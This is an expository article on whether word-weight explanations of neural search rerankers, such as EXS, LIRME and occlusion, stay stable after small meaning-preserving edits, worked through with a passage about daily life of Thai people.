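# Robustness of term-level explanations of neural rerankers to small, meaning-preserving document edits

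## Neural rerankers and explanations made of weighted words

A neural reranker is a neural network that scores how well a document answers a search query. Search engines use it to reorder a short list of documents that a faster method has already found. Because the score is a single number with no explanation, researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, have built tools that attribute it to individual words in the document, counting some as having raised the score and others as having lowered it. These explanations are of little use if they depend on incidental word choices. If replacing a word with a synonym greatly changes the list of important words, a reader can't tell which list to believe.

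### The two-stage search pipeline

Most systems with a neural reranker search in two steps. The first step matches words, usually with BM25, a formula that adds up a contribution from each query word found in the document. Rare words contribute more, each further repetition of a word adds less, and long documents receive a discount. An index makes this step fast, typically tens of milliseconds even for collections the size of the web (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*). Running a neural network over a million texts for each query is impractical, because the computation grows with every document scored, so the first step passes on only a small number of candidates. The reranker then scores each candidate again, and its scores usually decide the final order.

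Agarwal (2024), in *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval*, works through an example with the query "what is the daily life of thai people" and MS MARCO, a public collection of short passages with test queries. BM25 returned ten passages with scores between 8.96 and 10.47. The reranker scored three of them above 0.97 and the other seven below 0.001, and its top passage had ranked fifth under BM25. One query doesn't establish a general pattern, but this one illustrates what needs explaining, since counting words is enough to reconstruct the BM25 order but not the reranker's.

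### What a cross-encoder computes

The reranker in that example was a cross-encoder, which takes the query and the document together as one input and returns one relevance score. A bi-encoder, the main alternative, processes the two separately and compares the results. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input sequence consists of an opening marker, the query's tokens, a separator, the document's tokens and a closing separator. Many cross-encoders build on BERT, a language model Google presented in 2018 that accepts at most 512 tokens in total.

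Inside the network a vector, that is, a list of numbers, stands for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version of BERT and 24 in the large one. In every layer an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the tokens, query and document alike. After the last layer only the opening marker's vector goes any further. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, write the final step as

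$$P = \sigma\big(w_2 \cdot \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where $x$ is the marker's final vector, $W_1$, $w_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1.

No part of that formula belongs to a particular word. In BM25, the contribution of "thai" is one item in a sum, which a user can look up. A cross-encoder mixes "thai" with the other words in a dozen or more rounds before its influence reaches $x$, so that influence depends on what the other words are. Vast and colleagues traced this flow in three BERT-based cross-encoders, using both the kind of data the models had trained on and collections from other fields. Query and document tokens exchange information in both directions through most of the layers. Evidence of relevance then collects in the query's tokens and moves to the opening marker only in the last few layers.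 The smallest model seemed to rely on signs that a document is irrelevant, while the two larger ones relied on signs of relevance.

Experiments that only change the text and measure the score support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues summarise a set of them by Sean MacAvaney's group on monoBERT, the basic BERT cross-encoder. Shuffling the words within sentences had a large negative effect, which no table of fixed word values could reproduce, since every word was still there. Adding irrelevant sentences to the end of a document raised its score, while adding relevant terms there lowered it, the reverse of what most people would guess. Lin and colleagues judged existing accounts of how BERT ranks text to be "incomplete, to some extent inconsistent, and largely unsatisfying". Some years later, Vast and colleagues still call the mechanisms poorly understood.

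The score still has some structure. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, analysed one small cross-encoder and found components that work much like the parts of BM25. Thirteen attention heads (units that each perform their own attention step within a layer) measure how strongly the document's words match each query word, including near-synonyms. One direction in the model's vocabulary table tracks how rare a word is. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear formula of these measurements to the model's scores and tested it on pairs held back from the fitting, using 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 collections, grouped by query length. The median correlation between the formula's scores and the model's was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

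For this one model, much of the scoring amounts to flexible word matching, which a list of weighted words might convey. It is harder to say how much the list would lose. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may be due to nonlinear effects or components they did not examine. Their formula also uses measurements from inside the network, which are unavailable to an explainer that has only texts and scores. The formula assigns values only to query words. For a query about Quebec, the word "Toronto" in a document adds something to the match for "Quebec" but gets no value of its own.

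### Explanations of a ranking

The usual response to an opaque reranker is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate tool computes after the model is trained. Most such tools for search treat the reranker as a closed box. They submit a query and a text, record the score, then change the text and record the score again.

Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present *ir_explain*, a software library that gathers these tools for search, and sort explanations of rankings into pointwise, pairwise and listwise types. A pointwise explanation is a list of words with signed weights that is meant to account for the score or rank of one document for one query. The library's two pointwise explainers, EXS and LIRME, both produce such lists. A positive weight marks a word as having pushed the document up, a negative weight marks it as having pushed the document down, and the size of the weight indicates how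 strongly.

An example from Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, illustrates the differences. For the query "can you do yoga from a chair", the top passage, which offers ten yoga poses for a chair, scores 9.37, and the next, on a hip-opening sequence in a chair, scores 9.34. A pointwise explanation of the first passage would weight its words, presumably with "yoga" and "chair" near the top. A pairwise explanation would show why the first passage ranks above the second, often using a general rule such as "prefer the document with more occurrences of the query words". A listwise explanation would cover the whole ranking, typically with an expanded query that leads a simple ranker such as BM25 to produce nearly the same order.

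Pointwise weights are local. The weight of "chair" in the first passage applies only to that passage and query, and the same word may get a different weight in the second passage or under another query. A document and its reworded version therefore get separately computed explanations, even if the texts differ by only one word.

Some evidence suggests that a short list of words can be informative. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiao and others, who removed randomly chosen words from documents and rescored the documents with a BERT-based ranker. The score depended on only a few words in each document, and removing one of them often lowered it considerably. Many of these words were in the query or close in meaning to words that were. If a few words determine most of a score, a list can name them, and ideally that list would stay the same after an edit elsewhere in the text.

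### The robustness hypothesis

Saha and colleagues state that hope as a hypothesis. If $D'$ is a version of a document $D$ with nearly the same content, the pointwise explanations of the two should not differ much. They tried this on one edited passage about Thai life, where the EXS explanation changed sharply, and they called their analysis anecdotal. Agarwal's thesis states the idea with the extra condition that the edit should be too small to affect the model's prediction significantly. The thesis takes this version from general machine learning work, including a 2018 paper by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, and not from experiments on rankers.

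The extra condition matters more than it may seem to. An edit preserves meaning, in the sense relevant to search, when the document answers the query as it did before. A human reader can judge that. Whether the reranker gives the two versions the same score is another question, and only the reranker's output can settle it. Write $f(q, D)$ for the score that the reranker gives document $D$ for query $q$, and $E(q, D)$ for the list of weights that an explainer returns. Three properties then come apart:

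- The reranker is robust if similar documents get similar scores, so that $f(q, D)$ is close to $f(q, D')$.
- The explanation is robust if similar documents get similar weights, so that $E(q, D)$ is close to $E(q, D')$.
- The explanation is faithful if $E(q, D)$ reflects what the reranker actually responds to in $D$. No edited version comes into it.

Anand and colleagues use the term fidelity, which is very close in meaning to faithfulness, for the degree to which an explanation can reproduce the model's decisions. One way to measure it is to obtain a second prediction, for instance from only part of the input, and compute how well it agrees with the model's actual prediction.

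If a harmless edit moves a score from 0.98 to 0.40, the weights will probably change too, and they should, because a faithful explanation has to reflect the change in the reranker's behaviour. The instability comes from the reranker. Anand and colleagues warn that BERT-type rankers can be brittle under small adversarial changes, which are chosen to disrupt the model. Ordinary differences of style can also affect scores. In tests by MacAvaney's group, monoBERT scored informal wording slightly higher than formal wording, and fluent prose slightly higher than the prose of non-native speakers.

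Stable weights alone do not guarantee that an explanation reflects how the reranker scores documents. An explainer could ignore the reranker and always return the query words, each with a weight of +1. No document edit would change its output, so it would pass every robustness test, even though it would return the same list for a reranker that scored documents at random.

Term weights can change after a meaning-preserving edit even when the reranker and the explainer are both working correctly. Suppose a document uses the word "car" twice, and an editor changes one of the two to "automobile". A reranker that matches near-synonyms may well return the same score. But deleting "car" from the original removes all the evidence about cars, while deleting it from the edited version leaves "automobile" in place. A faithful explainer that measures importance by deletion should therefore give "car"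 a smaller weight after the edit. The hypothesis is thus better read as a reasonable expectation than as a law, and "should not differ much" has to allow for such shifts. However, this example only explains why the weight of "car" might shrink, not why it would turn negative.

A change in the weights alone does not show what caused it. A tester who publishes the two lists of weights without the two scores has not ruled out a fragile reranker as the cause.

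### Two meanings of "perturbation"

Papers on this subject use "perturbation" for two different operations. An explainer such as EXS or LIRME perturbs a document by removing words, usually at random, to produce the many variants from which it computes the weights. A tester perturbs a document by rewording it slightly to see whether the explanation changes. Saha and colleagues use both the word and the symbol $D'$ in both senses, and Agarwal also uses "perturbed" for both. Lu and colleagues use the term in a third sense, for documents to which they have deliberately added an extra signal. For example, they append the word "Quebec" to a sentence about Quebec to see which parts of the network react.

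Here, a sampled copy is a version of the document that the explainer makes by removing words. The removal is meant to damage the text, because the explainer estimates a word's weight from how the score changes in its absence. An edited document, written $D'$, is a lightly reworded version of the original $D$ that a tester makes, meant to preserve everything that bears on the query.

A robustness test involves both. The explainer computes weights from a batch of sampled copies of $D$, then from a new batch of sampled copies of $D'$. If words are removed at random, the two batches would differ even if $D$ and $D'$ were the same text, and so would the weights, at least a little. This difference between two explanations of one unedited document is called run-to-run variation, and it may account for part of any gap between the explanations of $D$ and $D'$.

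## How EXS and LIRME assign weights to words

*EXS* (Singh, 2018) and *LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) adapt LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations; Ribeiro et al., 2016) to search. LIME explains classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. EXS and LIRME follow the same steps until the reranker has scored the sampled copies. EXS then converts the scores into relevance labels, while LIRME uses them as they are.

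### The procedure taken from LIME

A reranker may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one particular document. LIME relies on that possibility. It approximates a model near a single input with a weighted sum, and for text the items in the sum are the words of the document. For a reranker the procedure has four steps:

1. The explainer makes sampled copies of the document by removing words, a different selection each time. For each copy it notes which of the document's distinct words remain, writing 1 for present and 0 for absent.
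2. The reranker scores every copy against the original query.
3. The explainer fits a surrogate model to the results. With $z_j$ for the presence of word $j$ and $m$ distinct words in all, the surrogate has the form $g(z) = b + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_m z_m$.
4. The explainer reports the coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_m$ as the weights of the words, usually only the largest.

No explainer can try every possible copy. The top passage for the query about Thai life is 41 words long and uses 31 different words. If each can be kept or removed, there are about two billion combinations. Singh set the sample at 2,000 copies. Agarwal's example with the ir_explain library uses 100, and with a sample that small, chance may determine whether minor words get positive or negative weights.

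Copies that have lost only a few words resemble the document more closely than copies that have lost most of them, and the fitting step can give them more influence. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, write the influence of a copy, for EXS and LIRME alike, as

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(z)^2}{h}\right)$$

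where $\mathrm{dist}(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $h$ sets how quickly the influence fades. A small $h$ makes the explanation more local, at the price of leaving fewer copies that count.

The fitting step returns weights even when the surrogate's weighted sum predicts scores far from the reranker's. Comparing the two sets of scores on the sampled copies would expose a bad fit, but Anand and colleagues point out that the original work on EXS includes no such check, and that Verma and Ganguly did not explicitly test faithfulness either. Singh's evidence for EXS on ranking is a demonstration with one query, "Rail Strikes", over a collection of news articles.

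### What a negative weight means

Suppose that only two words of a document, A and B, affect its score. The reranker gives the whole document 0.90. Without A the score is 0.10, without B it is 0.95, and without both it is 0.15. If the four versions count equally and the fitting step does not penalise large weights, the weight of a word is simply the average score of the versions that contain it minus the average score of those that don't:

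$$w_A = \frac{0.90 + 0.95}{2} - \frac{0.10 + 0.15}{2} = 0.80$$

$$w_B = \frac{0.90 + 0.10}{2} - \frac{0.95 + 0.15}{2} = -0.05$$

B's negative weight means that copies containing B scored slightly lower, on average, than copies without it. It does not mean that B contradicts the query or that a human reader would find B off-topic.

Singh's demonstration used DRMM, a pre-BERT neural ranker from 2016 that counts how many document words fall at each level of similarity to the query words. For the article that DRMM ranked first, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted towards relevance and "jimmy" counted against it. Singh interprets these weights as predictions that removing "jimmy" or "state" can raise the article's relevance and that removing "strike" can greatly reduce it.

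That interpretation is reasonable but only approximate. The weight of "jimmy" is an average over copies of the article that also lack many other words, so it can differ from the effect of deleting only "jimmy" whenever a word's effect depends on its neighbours, as it does in a cross-encoder. Singh did not report deleting the words and rescoring the article.

### Three ways to remove words

The weights also depend on how the explainer alters the text. The ir_explain library offers three samplers for this, which, according to Saha and colleagues, cover all the strategies proposed for EXS and LIRME.

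The random sampler removes a random number of words, independently of one another. A copy of the Thai passage might keep "important", "life", "Thai" and "fun" but lose most of the words that connect them. If the explainer removes occurrences individually, a copy can keep one "Thai" and lose the other. A surrogate that records only whether a word is present would then treat that copy as if it had kept both.

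The masking sampler cuts the text into chunks and keeps each chunk with a fixed probability. The user sets the chunk size and the probability. This preserves short stretches of natural wording, which probably suits a cross-encoder better, but it makes it hard to separate the effects of neighbouring words. With chunks of five words, the third chunk of the Thai passage is "love to have fun together". The words "love", "have" and "fun" occur nowhere else in the passage, so if the chunk boundaries stay fixed, the three are always kept or removed together. The copies then don't show which of them affected the score, and a method such as ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives all three the same weight.

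The term-frequency sampler works from the document's entry in the search index rather than from its running text. The entry lists the document's terms and how often each occurs. The sampler picks some of these terms at random and writes each one into the copy as often as it occurs in the document. The index keeps stems instead of full words, and one of Agarwal's lists of index terms includes "languag", "siames" and "festiv". A reranker trained on ordinary prose would receive stems like these without the original word order.

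Stems have one advantage for robustness. The random sampler gives "thing" and "things" separate weights, while an index that strips the plural ending would treat them as one term. An edit that changes only a word's ending might then leave the list of terms unchanged.

Anand and colleagues report that Verma and Ganguly compared several sampling strategies on the TREC-8 test collection. Choosing words uniformly, or favoring words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, gave better explanations than strategies that used word positions. The ranker was a Jelinek-Mercer language model, a traditional formula that uses word frequencies and ignores word order, so position is of little use in explaining it. The result may not hold for neural cross-encoders, since shuffling the words within sentences sharply reduced the performance of monoBERT.

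### How EXS turns scores into labels

LIME expects the model to return a probability for each category. A classifier does this for any text, even a damaged one, but a reranker returns a score, and a score of 0.50 alone is not enough to tell whether a document is relevant. Singh's solution was to compare each copy with the documents that the reranker had already ranked for the same query. EXS offers three rules for this comparison, each of which sets a label $y$ that stands for the probability that the copy is relevant. Let $s$ be the score of a sampled copy, $s_1$ that of the top-ranked document and $s_k$ that of the document at rank $k$.

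The top-k binary rule treats a copy as relevant if it would beat the document at rank $k$:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > s_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score-based rule starts from 1 and subtracts the relative gap between the copy and the top document:

$$y = 1 - \frac{s_1 - s}{s_1}$$

A copy that scores at least as high as the top document gets a label of 1. The rank-based rule uses the position that the copy would take in the list:

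$$y = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mathrm{rank}}{k} & \text{if } s > s_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score-based formula looks more complicated than it is. Splitting the fraction gives

$$y = 1 - \frac{s_1}{s_1} + \frac{s}{s_1} = \frac{s}{s_1}$$

so the label is the copy's score divided by the top document's score. This only makes sense if the top score is positive. Some rerankers return the raw number from the last step of the network, before any function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and that number can be negative. If the top document scored −2 and a copy scored −4, the formula would give the copy a label of 2, above the label of the better document.

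Singh's surrogate is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses a weighted sum of words to separate relevant from irrelevant copies with as wide a gap as possible. The ir_explain version also offers logistic regression, another linear classifier. Both work most naturally with labels of 0 and 1, which only the top-k binary rule produces. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage instead describe EXS with support vector regression, a variant that also accepts labels between 0 and 1.

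EXS can also explain why one document ranks above another. It sets $k$ to the rank of the lower document, so that a perturbed copy of the higher document counts as relevant only if it still ranks above the lower one. The threshold has a clear meaning in this case, but the choice of $k$ is much more arbitrary when EXS explains a single document.

### The three rules on ten real scores

Agarwal's query about Thai life shows how much that choice can matter. The reranker gave the ten passages scores of 0.98601, 0.98405, 0.97951, 0.00052, 0.00040, 0.00006, 0.00003, 0.00003, 0.00002 and 0.00002. The drop from third to fourth place covers almost the whole range of possible scores.

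If a sampled copy of the top passage scores 0.50, it has lost about half of the original score but still scores far above the seven weak passages. Under top-k binary with $k = 3$, it has to beat 0.97951, so its label is 0. With $k = 4$, it has to beat only 0.00052, so its label is 1. The score-based rule gives 0.50 / 0.98601, or about 0.51. Under the rank-based rule with $k = 10$, the copy would come fourth, behind the three strong passages, and its label would be 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. That rank assumes the original passage stays in the list. If the copy replaced it, the copy would come third and get 0.7.

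The same calculation for three more copies shows where each rule is sensitive.

| Score of the copy | Top-k binary, k = 3 | Top-k binary, k = 4 | Score-based | Rank-based, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |

With $k = 3$, a copy of the top passage counts as irrelevant if its score drops by more than 0.0065. Removing a word that lowers the score by 0.01 therefore changes the label as much as removing one that lowers it by 0.98. With $k = 4$, a copy can lose nearly all of its score and keep the same label. The rank-based rule gives 0.6 to every score between 0.00052 and 0.97951, yet it distinguishes 0.001 from 0.0001, a difference hardly anyone would care about. Only the score-based labels change in proportion to the scores.

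The weights depend directly on these labels. If removing a word typically lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.50, the word looks important under $k = 3$ and irrelevant under $k = 4$, even though the document, query and reranker are the same. If all the sampled copies fall on one side of the threshold, they get the same label and the classifier has nothing to separate.

It is not clear which $k$ produced the EXS weights in Agarwal's thesis. The printed call specifies the top-k binary rule, a linear SVM and 100 sampled copies, but no value for $k$, and the package page from Saha and colleagues does not give a default. The call does pass the scores of all ten passages and the rank of the passage in question, which suggests at least two possibilities. With $k = 10$, the threshold would be 0.00002, and only copies as weak as the worst passage in the list would count as irrelevant. With $k = 1$, a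 copy would have to outscore the intact top passage to count as relevant. The code may just as well use a hard-coded value. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore set $k$ explicitly and report it.

All three rules also make an EXS explanation depend on documents other than the one it explains. If the first search stage had found one more passage about Thai life, and the reranker had given it 0.98, the fourth-best score would have been 0.97951 instead of 0.00052. The top-k binary labels for $k = 4$ would have changed for many copies, and the weights would probably have changed too, without any edit to the passage. A robustness test therefore has to keep the rest of the list fixed, or it will mix the effect of the edit with the effect of changes in the other documents.

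### Which way the labels run

Published descriptions of EXS disagree on the direction of the score-based label. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage give the target of the surrogate as

$$\tilde{y} = \frac{s_{\max} - s}{s_{\max}}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. This is the distance below the top, without the "1 −" in front. The best copies then get labels near 0 and the worst get labels near 1.

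The difference would reverse the sign of every weight. If $y$ is close to $b + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_m z_m$, then $\tilde{y} = 1 - y$ is close to $(1 - b) - w_1 z_1 - \dots - w_m z_m$. The fit is equally good and each weight has the same size, but a word that raises the score now gets a negative weight. In the Thai example, a word such as "life" would appear to count against the passage.

Singh's paper confirms that the formula should include the "1 −". It defines the label as the probability that the copy is relevant and assigns 1 to any copy that scores at least as high as the top document. Agarwal's thesis has the same formula. The 2022 version may be a mistake in the write-up, or it may match the code used in that study. The study concerned rankers with numeric inputs, such as the BM25 score of a title, rather than words. One of its accuracy measures selects the most important inputs by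 the absolute size of their weights, so a reversed sign would not affect it.

Singh describes a second reversal in EXS, where words with a negative coefficient indicate the relevant class. Singh calls this "an artifact of LIME", and it probably arose because the LIME software reported its coefficients for the irrelevant class. Users don't see the reversal, because the interface draws words that favour relevance as green bars whatever their raw sign. In ir_explain, a positive weight means that a word helped the document. Agarwal's results fit that convention, since the largest positive EXS weights for the top Thai passage went to "life" (12.80) and "thai" (11.54), both query words.

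Two implementations of the same explainer can give a word weights with opposite signs because they use different sign conventions, and both can be correct. A tester who compares weights from different software has to check these conventions before counting sign flips.

### LIRME's regression on raw scores

LIRME does without labels. It fits the surrogate directly to the scores that the reranker gave the sampled copies, by default with ridge regression, as Agarwal describes it. Ridge regression looks for the weights that minimise

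$$\sum_i \pi_i \big(s_i - b - w \cdot z_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

where $s_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $z_i$ is its row of ones and zeros, and $\pi_i$ is the influence of the copy in the fit. The first part measures how badly the surrogate misses the scores. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there are few copies or when several words tend to disappear together.

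Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage describe LIRME with a lasso penalty instead, which sums the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but generally leaves every word with a nonzero one, while the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those words from the explanation. When two words carry nearly the same information, the lasso may keep only one, and a small change in the data can decide which. A report of an experiment with LIRME should therefore name the penalty as well as the sampler.

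A LIRME weight is a predicted change in the reranker's score. If "thai" has a weight of 0.20, the surrogate predicts a score 0.20 higher for a copy with the word than for the same copy without it. An EXS weight from an SVM shows how strongly a word pushes a copy towards the relevant side of the SVM's boundary. The EXS weight of 12.80 for "life" can't be a change in score, because this reranker's scores run from 0 to 1. It is useful only in comparison with other weights in the same explanation, so subtracting a LIRME weight from it would be meaningless.

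EXS and LIRME differ less under the score-based rule, which divides every score by 0.98601 and so multiplies it by about 1.014. If EXS used those labels with the same copies and the same ridge regression as LIRME, its weights would be LIRME's multiplied by the same factor, apart from the effect of any copies that outscored the top passage. Most of the disagreement must then come from the binary and rank-based labels, the type of surrogate and the samplers.

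Fitting a sum to a reranker whose output changes abruptly is still difficult with raw scores. None of the ten passages scored between 0.00052 and 0.97951. If the sampled copies are similar, most of their scores will also be close to 0 or 1, and LIRME will be fitting nearly binary labels. Its advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

LIRME also does not use the other documents in the list. Adding a document to the list can change the passage's rank but not its LIRME weights, because neither the altered copies of the passage nor their scores depend on the other documents. This makes LIRME easier to use in a controlled comparison of an original and an edited document.

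### Occlusion as a comparison without sampling

Occlusion measures a word's importance by masking it and recording the change in the score. It needs neither random copies nor a surrogate. Agarwal's version masks all occurrences of a term at once and divides the change by their number:

$$\mathrm{occ}(t) = \frac{f(q, D) - f(q, D_{-t})}{n_t}$$

Here $D_{-t}$ is the document with term $t$ masked, and $n_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $D$. The result is positive if masking the term lowers the score. The Thai passage would need 32 scores, one for the intact text and one for each of its 31 different words. If the reranker always returns the same score for the same text, repeating the procedure gives the same result.

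Agarwal divides by the number of occurrences because masking a word everywhere has a greater effect when the word occurs more often. The division never changes a sign, but it can change the order of the words. "Thai" occurs twice in the passage and "fun" once. If masking "Thai" lowered the score by 0.30 and masking "fun" lowered it by 0.20, "Thai" would have the larger total effect, but its value after the division would be 0.15, lower than the 0.20 for "fun".

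Dividing evenly also assumes that each occurrence contributes the same amount, which may not be true. If one "Thai" is enough for the reranker, masking either occurrence alone would leave the score unchanged, while masking both might lower it by 0.60. The formula would give 0.30 per occurrence, which matches neither result. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the undivided change.

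Occlusion removes one word while all the others stay in place, whereas a surrogate averages over copies that lack many words at once. The two can disagree even when both work correctly, and Agarwal found only weak agreement between occlusion and EXS on average. The occlusion result is therefore better treated as a second, different measurement than as a ground truth for explanations, which is what Agarwal calls it.

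The earlier example of a document about cars shows how much they can differ. Suppose the reranker returns 1 if a text contains "car" or "automobile" and 0 if it contains neither. The original uses "car" twice. Masking both occurrences lowers the score by 1, and dividing by two gives an occlusion value of 0.5. After an editor changes one "car" to "automobile", masking either word alone doesn't change the score, so both have an occlusion value of 0.

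A surrogate gives different numbers. Suppose the explainer keeps each distinct word with probability one half, removes every occurrence of the words it drops, and fits an ordinary regression to all possible copies. In the original, "car" has a weight of 1 because the score depends on that word alone. In the edited document, copies with "car" always score 1, and copies without it score 1 only if they keep "automobile", which half of them do. "Car" and "automobile" therefore each get a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

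The reranker gives the full text a score of 1 both before and after the edit. Occlusion, which is deterministic, drops both words from the explanation after the edit, while the surrogate keeps them but gives "car" a smaller weight. So an explainer that returns the same result on every run can still produce a very different explanation after a harmless edit.

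## One test in detail: the edited passage about Thai life

The document about cars is invented, but Saha and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on a real passage with a real reranker to demonstrate their ir_explain library. They first posted the test in April 2024 and presented the library in July 2025 at SIGIR, the main academic conference on search. In June 2024, Agarwal, a co-author, described the same pair of texts in a master's thesis and reported a partly different result. Both accounts concern ranking and rest on this single pair.

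### The passage and its three edits

The query is again "what is the daily life of thai people", from DL-HARD, a set of difficult test queries. The passage is number 8139255 in MS MARCO, the one the reranker moved from fifth place to first. Human assessors had judged it highly relevant.

In the SIGIR version, Saha and colleagues call the reranker only "SBERT", short for Sentence-BERT, a name most people in the field associate with bi-encoders. The model is a cross-encoder, ms-marco-electra-base, built on ELECTRA, a close relative of BERT. A footnote in their first version names it, and Agarwal's code loads it. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs that footnote or the thesis.

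The passage is about "sanuk", a Thai word that Saha and colleagues translate as "having fun". It describes sanuk as an important part of everyday life and gives examples such as eating together and chatting with friends. Saha and colleagues made three changes to the passage to build the edited document $D'$.

| Original $D$ | Edited $D'$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "can represent many things" | "can represents many things" | Verb ending |
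| "For Thai people" | "For most Thai people" | Added word |
| "with several persons" | "with multiple persons" | Synonym |

The edited passage keeps 39 of the original's 41 words in the same order. All three changes are in the last two of the four sentences.

Saha and colleagues meant these edits to preserve the document's intent, and for this query they seem to, since a reader learns the same things about Thai life from either version. But the edits also introduce a grammatical error, "can represents", and the word "most" turns a statement about Thai people in general into one about a majority of them. A reranker might respond to either change.

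### The result in the paper

For each version, Saha and colleagues show ten words from the EXS explanation, the five that count most in the passage's favour and the five that count most against it. Only three words appear in both lists:

- "represent", which became "represents" in the edited version, has a strongly negative weight in both.
- "sanuk" has a negative weight in both.
- "important" has a positive weight in the original and a negative one in the edited version.

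The word whose sign flipped, "important", had not been edited. It is the second word of the passage, and the nearest edit is 16 words further on, in a different sentence. The word with the new ending stayed strongly negative.

The paper's discussion swaps the two forms, placing "represents" in $D$ and "represent" in $D'$. The paper's table of the two texts has "represent" in $D$ and "represents" in $D'$, and the copy of the original passage that Agarwal prints also has "represent". The error appears in both the first version and the SIGIR version. It doesn't affect the result, because both forms have strongly negative weights.

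The count of three shared words also depends on treating "represent" and "represents" as one word, as a human reader would. An explainer that works on the words as written may treat them as two, as the EXS run in the thesis did with "thing" and "things". If only identical spellings count, the two lists share two words, of which only "sanuk" keeps its sign.

None of the words shared by the two explanations is in the query. The passage contains four query words, "is", "life", "thai" and "people", and each appears in at most one of the two lists.

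A rough calculation gives a sense of how small an overlap of three is. The original has 31 different words and the edited version has 32. Thirty of them match, if "represent" and "represents" count as a match. Two lists of ten words drawn at random would then share

$$30 \times \frac{10}{31} \times \frac{10}{32} \approx 3$$

words on average. If the authors first removed stop words (very common words such as "to" and "with"), fewer than twenty words would remain in each version, and random lists would share five or more. The overlap in the paper is no better than chance on either assumption. This doesn't mean that the weights are random, since "represent" came out strongly negative both times, but the choice of words gives a user very little to rely on.

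### Whether "sanuk" should count against the passage

Saha and colleagues also object to the negative weight EXS gives "sanuk", which they consider the most important word in the passage for a user. Agarwal makes a similar point, citing a book on Thai customs in which sanuk is the idea that fun is a regular part of everyday life.

This objection is about whether the weight for "sanuk" matches what a person would expect, not about robustness. EXS was stable on this word, since the weight was negative both before and after the edit. The mismatch is a problem only if the reranker responds to "sanuk" as a person would.

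There is some evidence that EXS is describing the reranker correctly. Agarwal also ran occlusion on the original passage, and "sanuk" again came out negative, meaning that the reranker's score rose when the word was masked. Agarwal suggests that the reranker may not connect "sanuk" with Thai culture because its tokenizer splits the word into "san" and "uk". In that case, the fault would lie in the reranker rather than in EXS.

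In Agarwal's run on the same unedited passage, LIRME gave the opposite result, ranking "sanuk" as the most important word. Agarwal does not explain the disagreement. The two explanations also differ on "eat", which has a weight of 2.98 in EXS and a small negative weight in LIRME. The LIRME run used the masking sampler, so the difference could come from the sampler as easily as from the explainer. Either way, the sign of a word's weight can depend on the choice of tool, even when the document is unedited.

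Some other explainers in the library count "sanuk" as helpful for this query. Saha and colleagues applied four listwise methods to the results of TCT-ColBERT, another neural ranker, and two of them included "sanuk" among the terms that describe its ranking. This doesn't establish how ms-marco-electra-base weights the word, because the model is different and a listwise explanation covers many passages at once. But it suggests that not every neural ranker would give "sanuk" a negative weight.

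### The result in the thesis

Agarwal uses the same two texts, reranker and explainer as the paper and also finds that the two explanations differ considerably, but some details are different. In the thesis, "life" is the most positive word in both versions, and "represent" or "represents" is the most negative. The word that changes sign is "thai", which has the second-largest positive weight in the original and a negative weight in the edited version.

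A user would probably find this flip more troubling than the one in the paper. "Important" could occur in a passage on any subject, while "thai" is in the query and occurs twice in the passage. All three methods that Agarwal tried on the original passage counted "thai" in its favour. EXS ranked the word second, LIRME third and occlusion first. A user who saw only the explanation of the edited version would have to conclude that a passage about Thai people scored well in spite of the word "Thai".

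The edits did not change "thai" either, but one added "most" directly before the second "Thai". A reranker that reads words in context could therefore treat that occurrence differently. It is harder to see why this would turn the word from one of the terms counting most strongly in the passage's favour into one counting against it.

The table shows what the two accounts report about the main words.

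| Word | In the query? | Paper, $D$ | Paper, $D'$ | Thesis, $D$ | Thesis, $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| life | Yes | In one list at most | In one list at most | Most positive (12.80) | Most positive |
| thai | Yes | In one list at most | In one list at most | Positive (11.54) | Negative |
| important | No | Positive | Negative | Not in the top ten | Not discussed |
| sanuk | No | Negative | Negative | Negative | Not discussed |
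| represent(s) | No | Strongly negative | Strongly negative | Most negative | Most negative |

EXS looks slightly better in the thesis than in the paper, because the words at the two extremes stayed in place. If the word order were random, the chance of both versions having the same first word and the same last word would be about 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 300 with stop words removed. This calculation is generous to EXS because the pattern it tests was noticed only after the results were in. Even so, the thesis explanations seem unlikely to be pure noise. The most extreme weights may hold steady while the less extreme ones shift, but "thai" doesn't fit that idea well, because it was second from the top.

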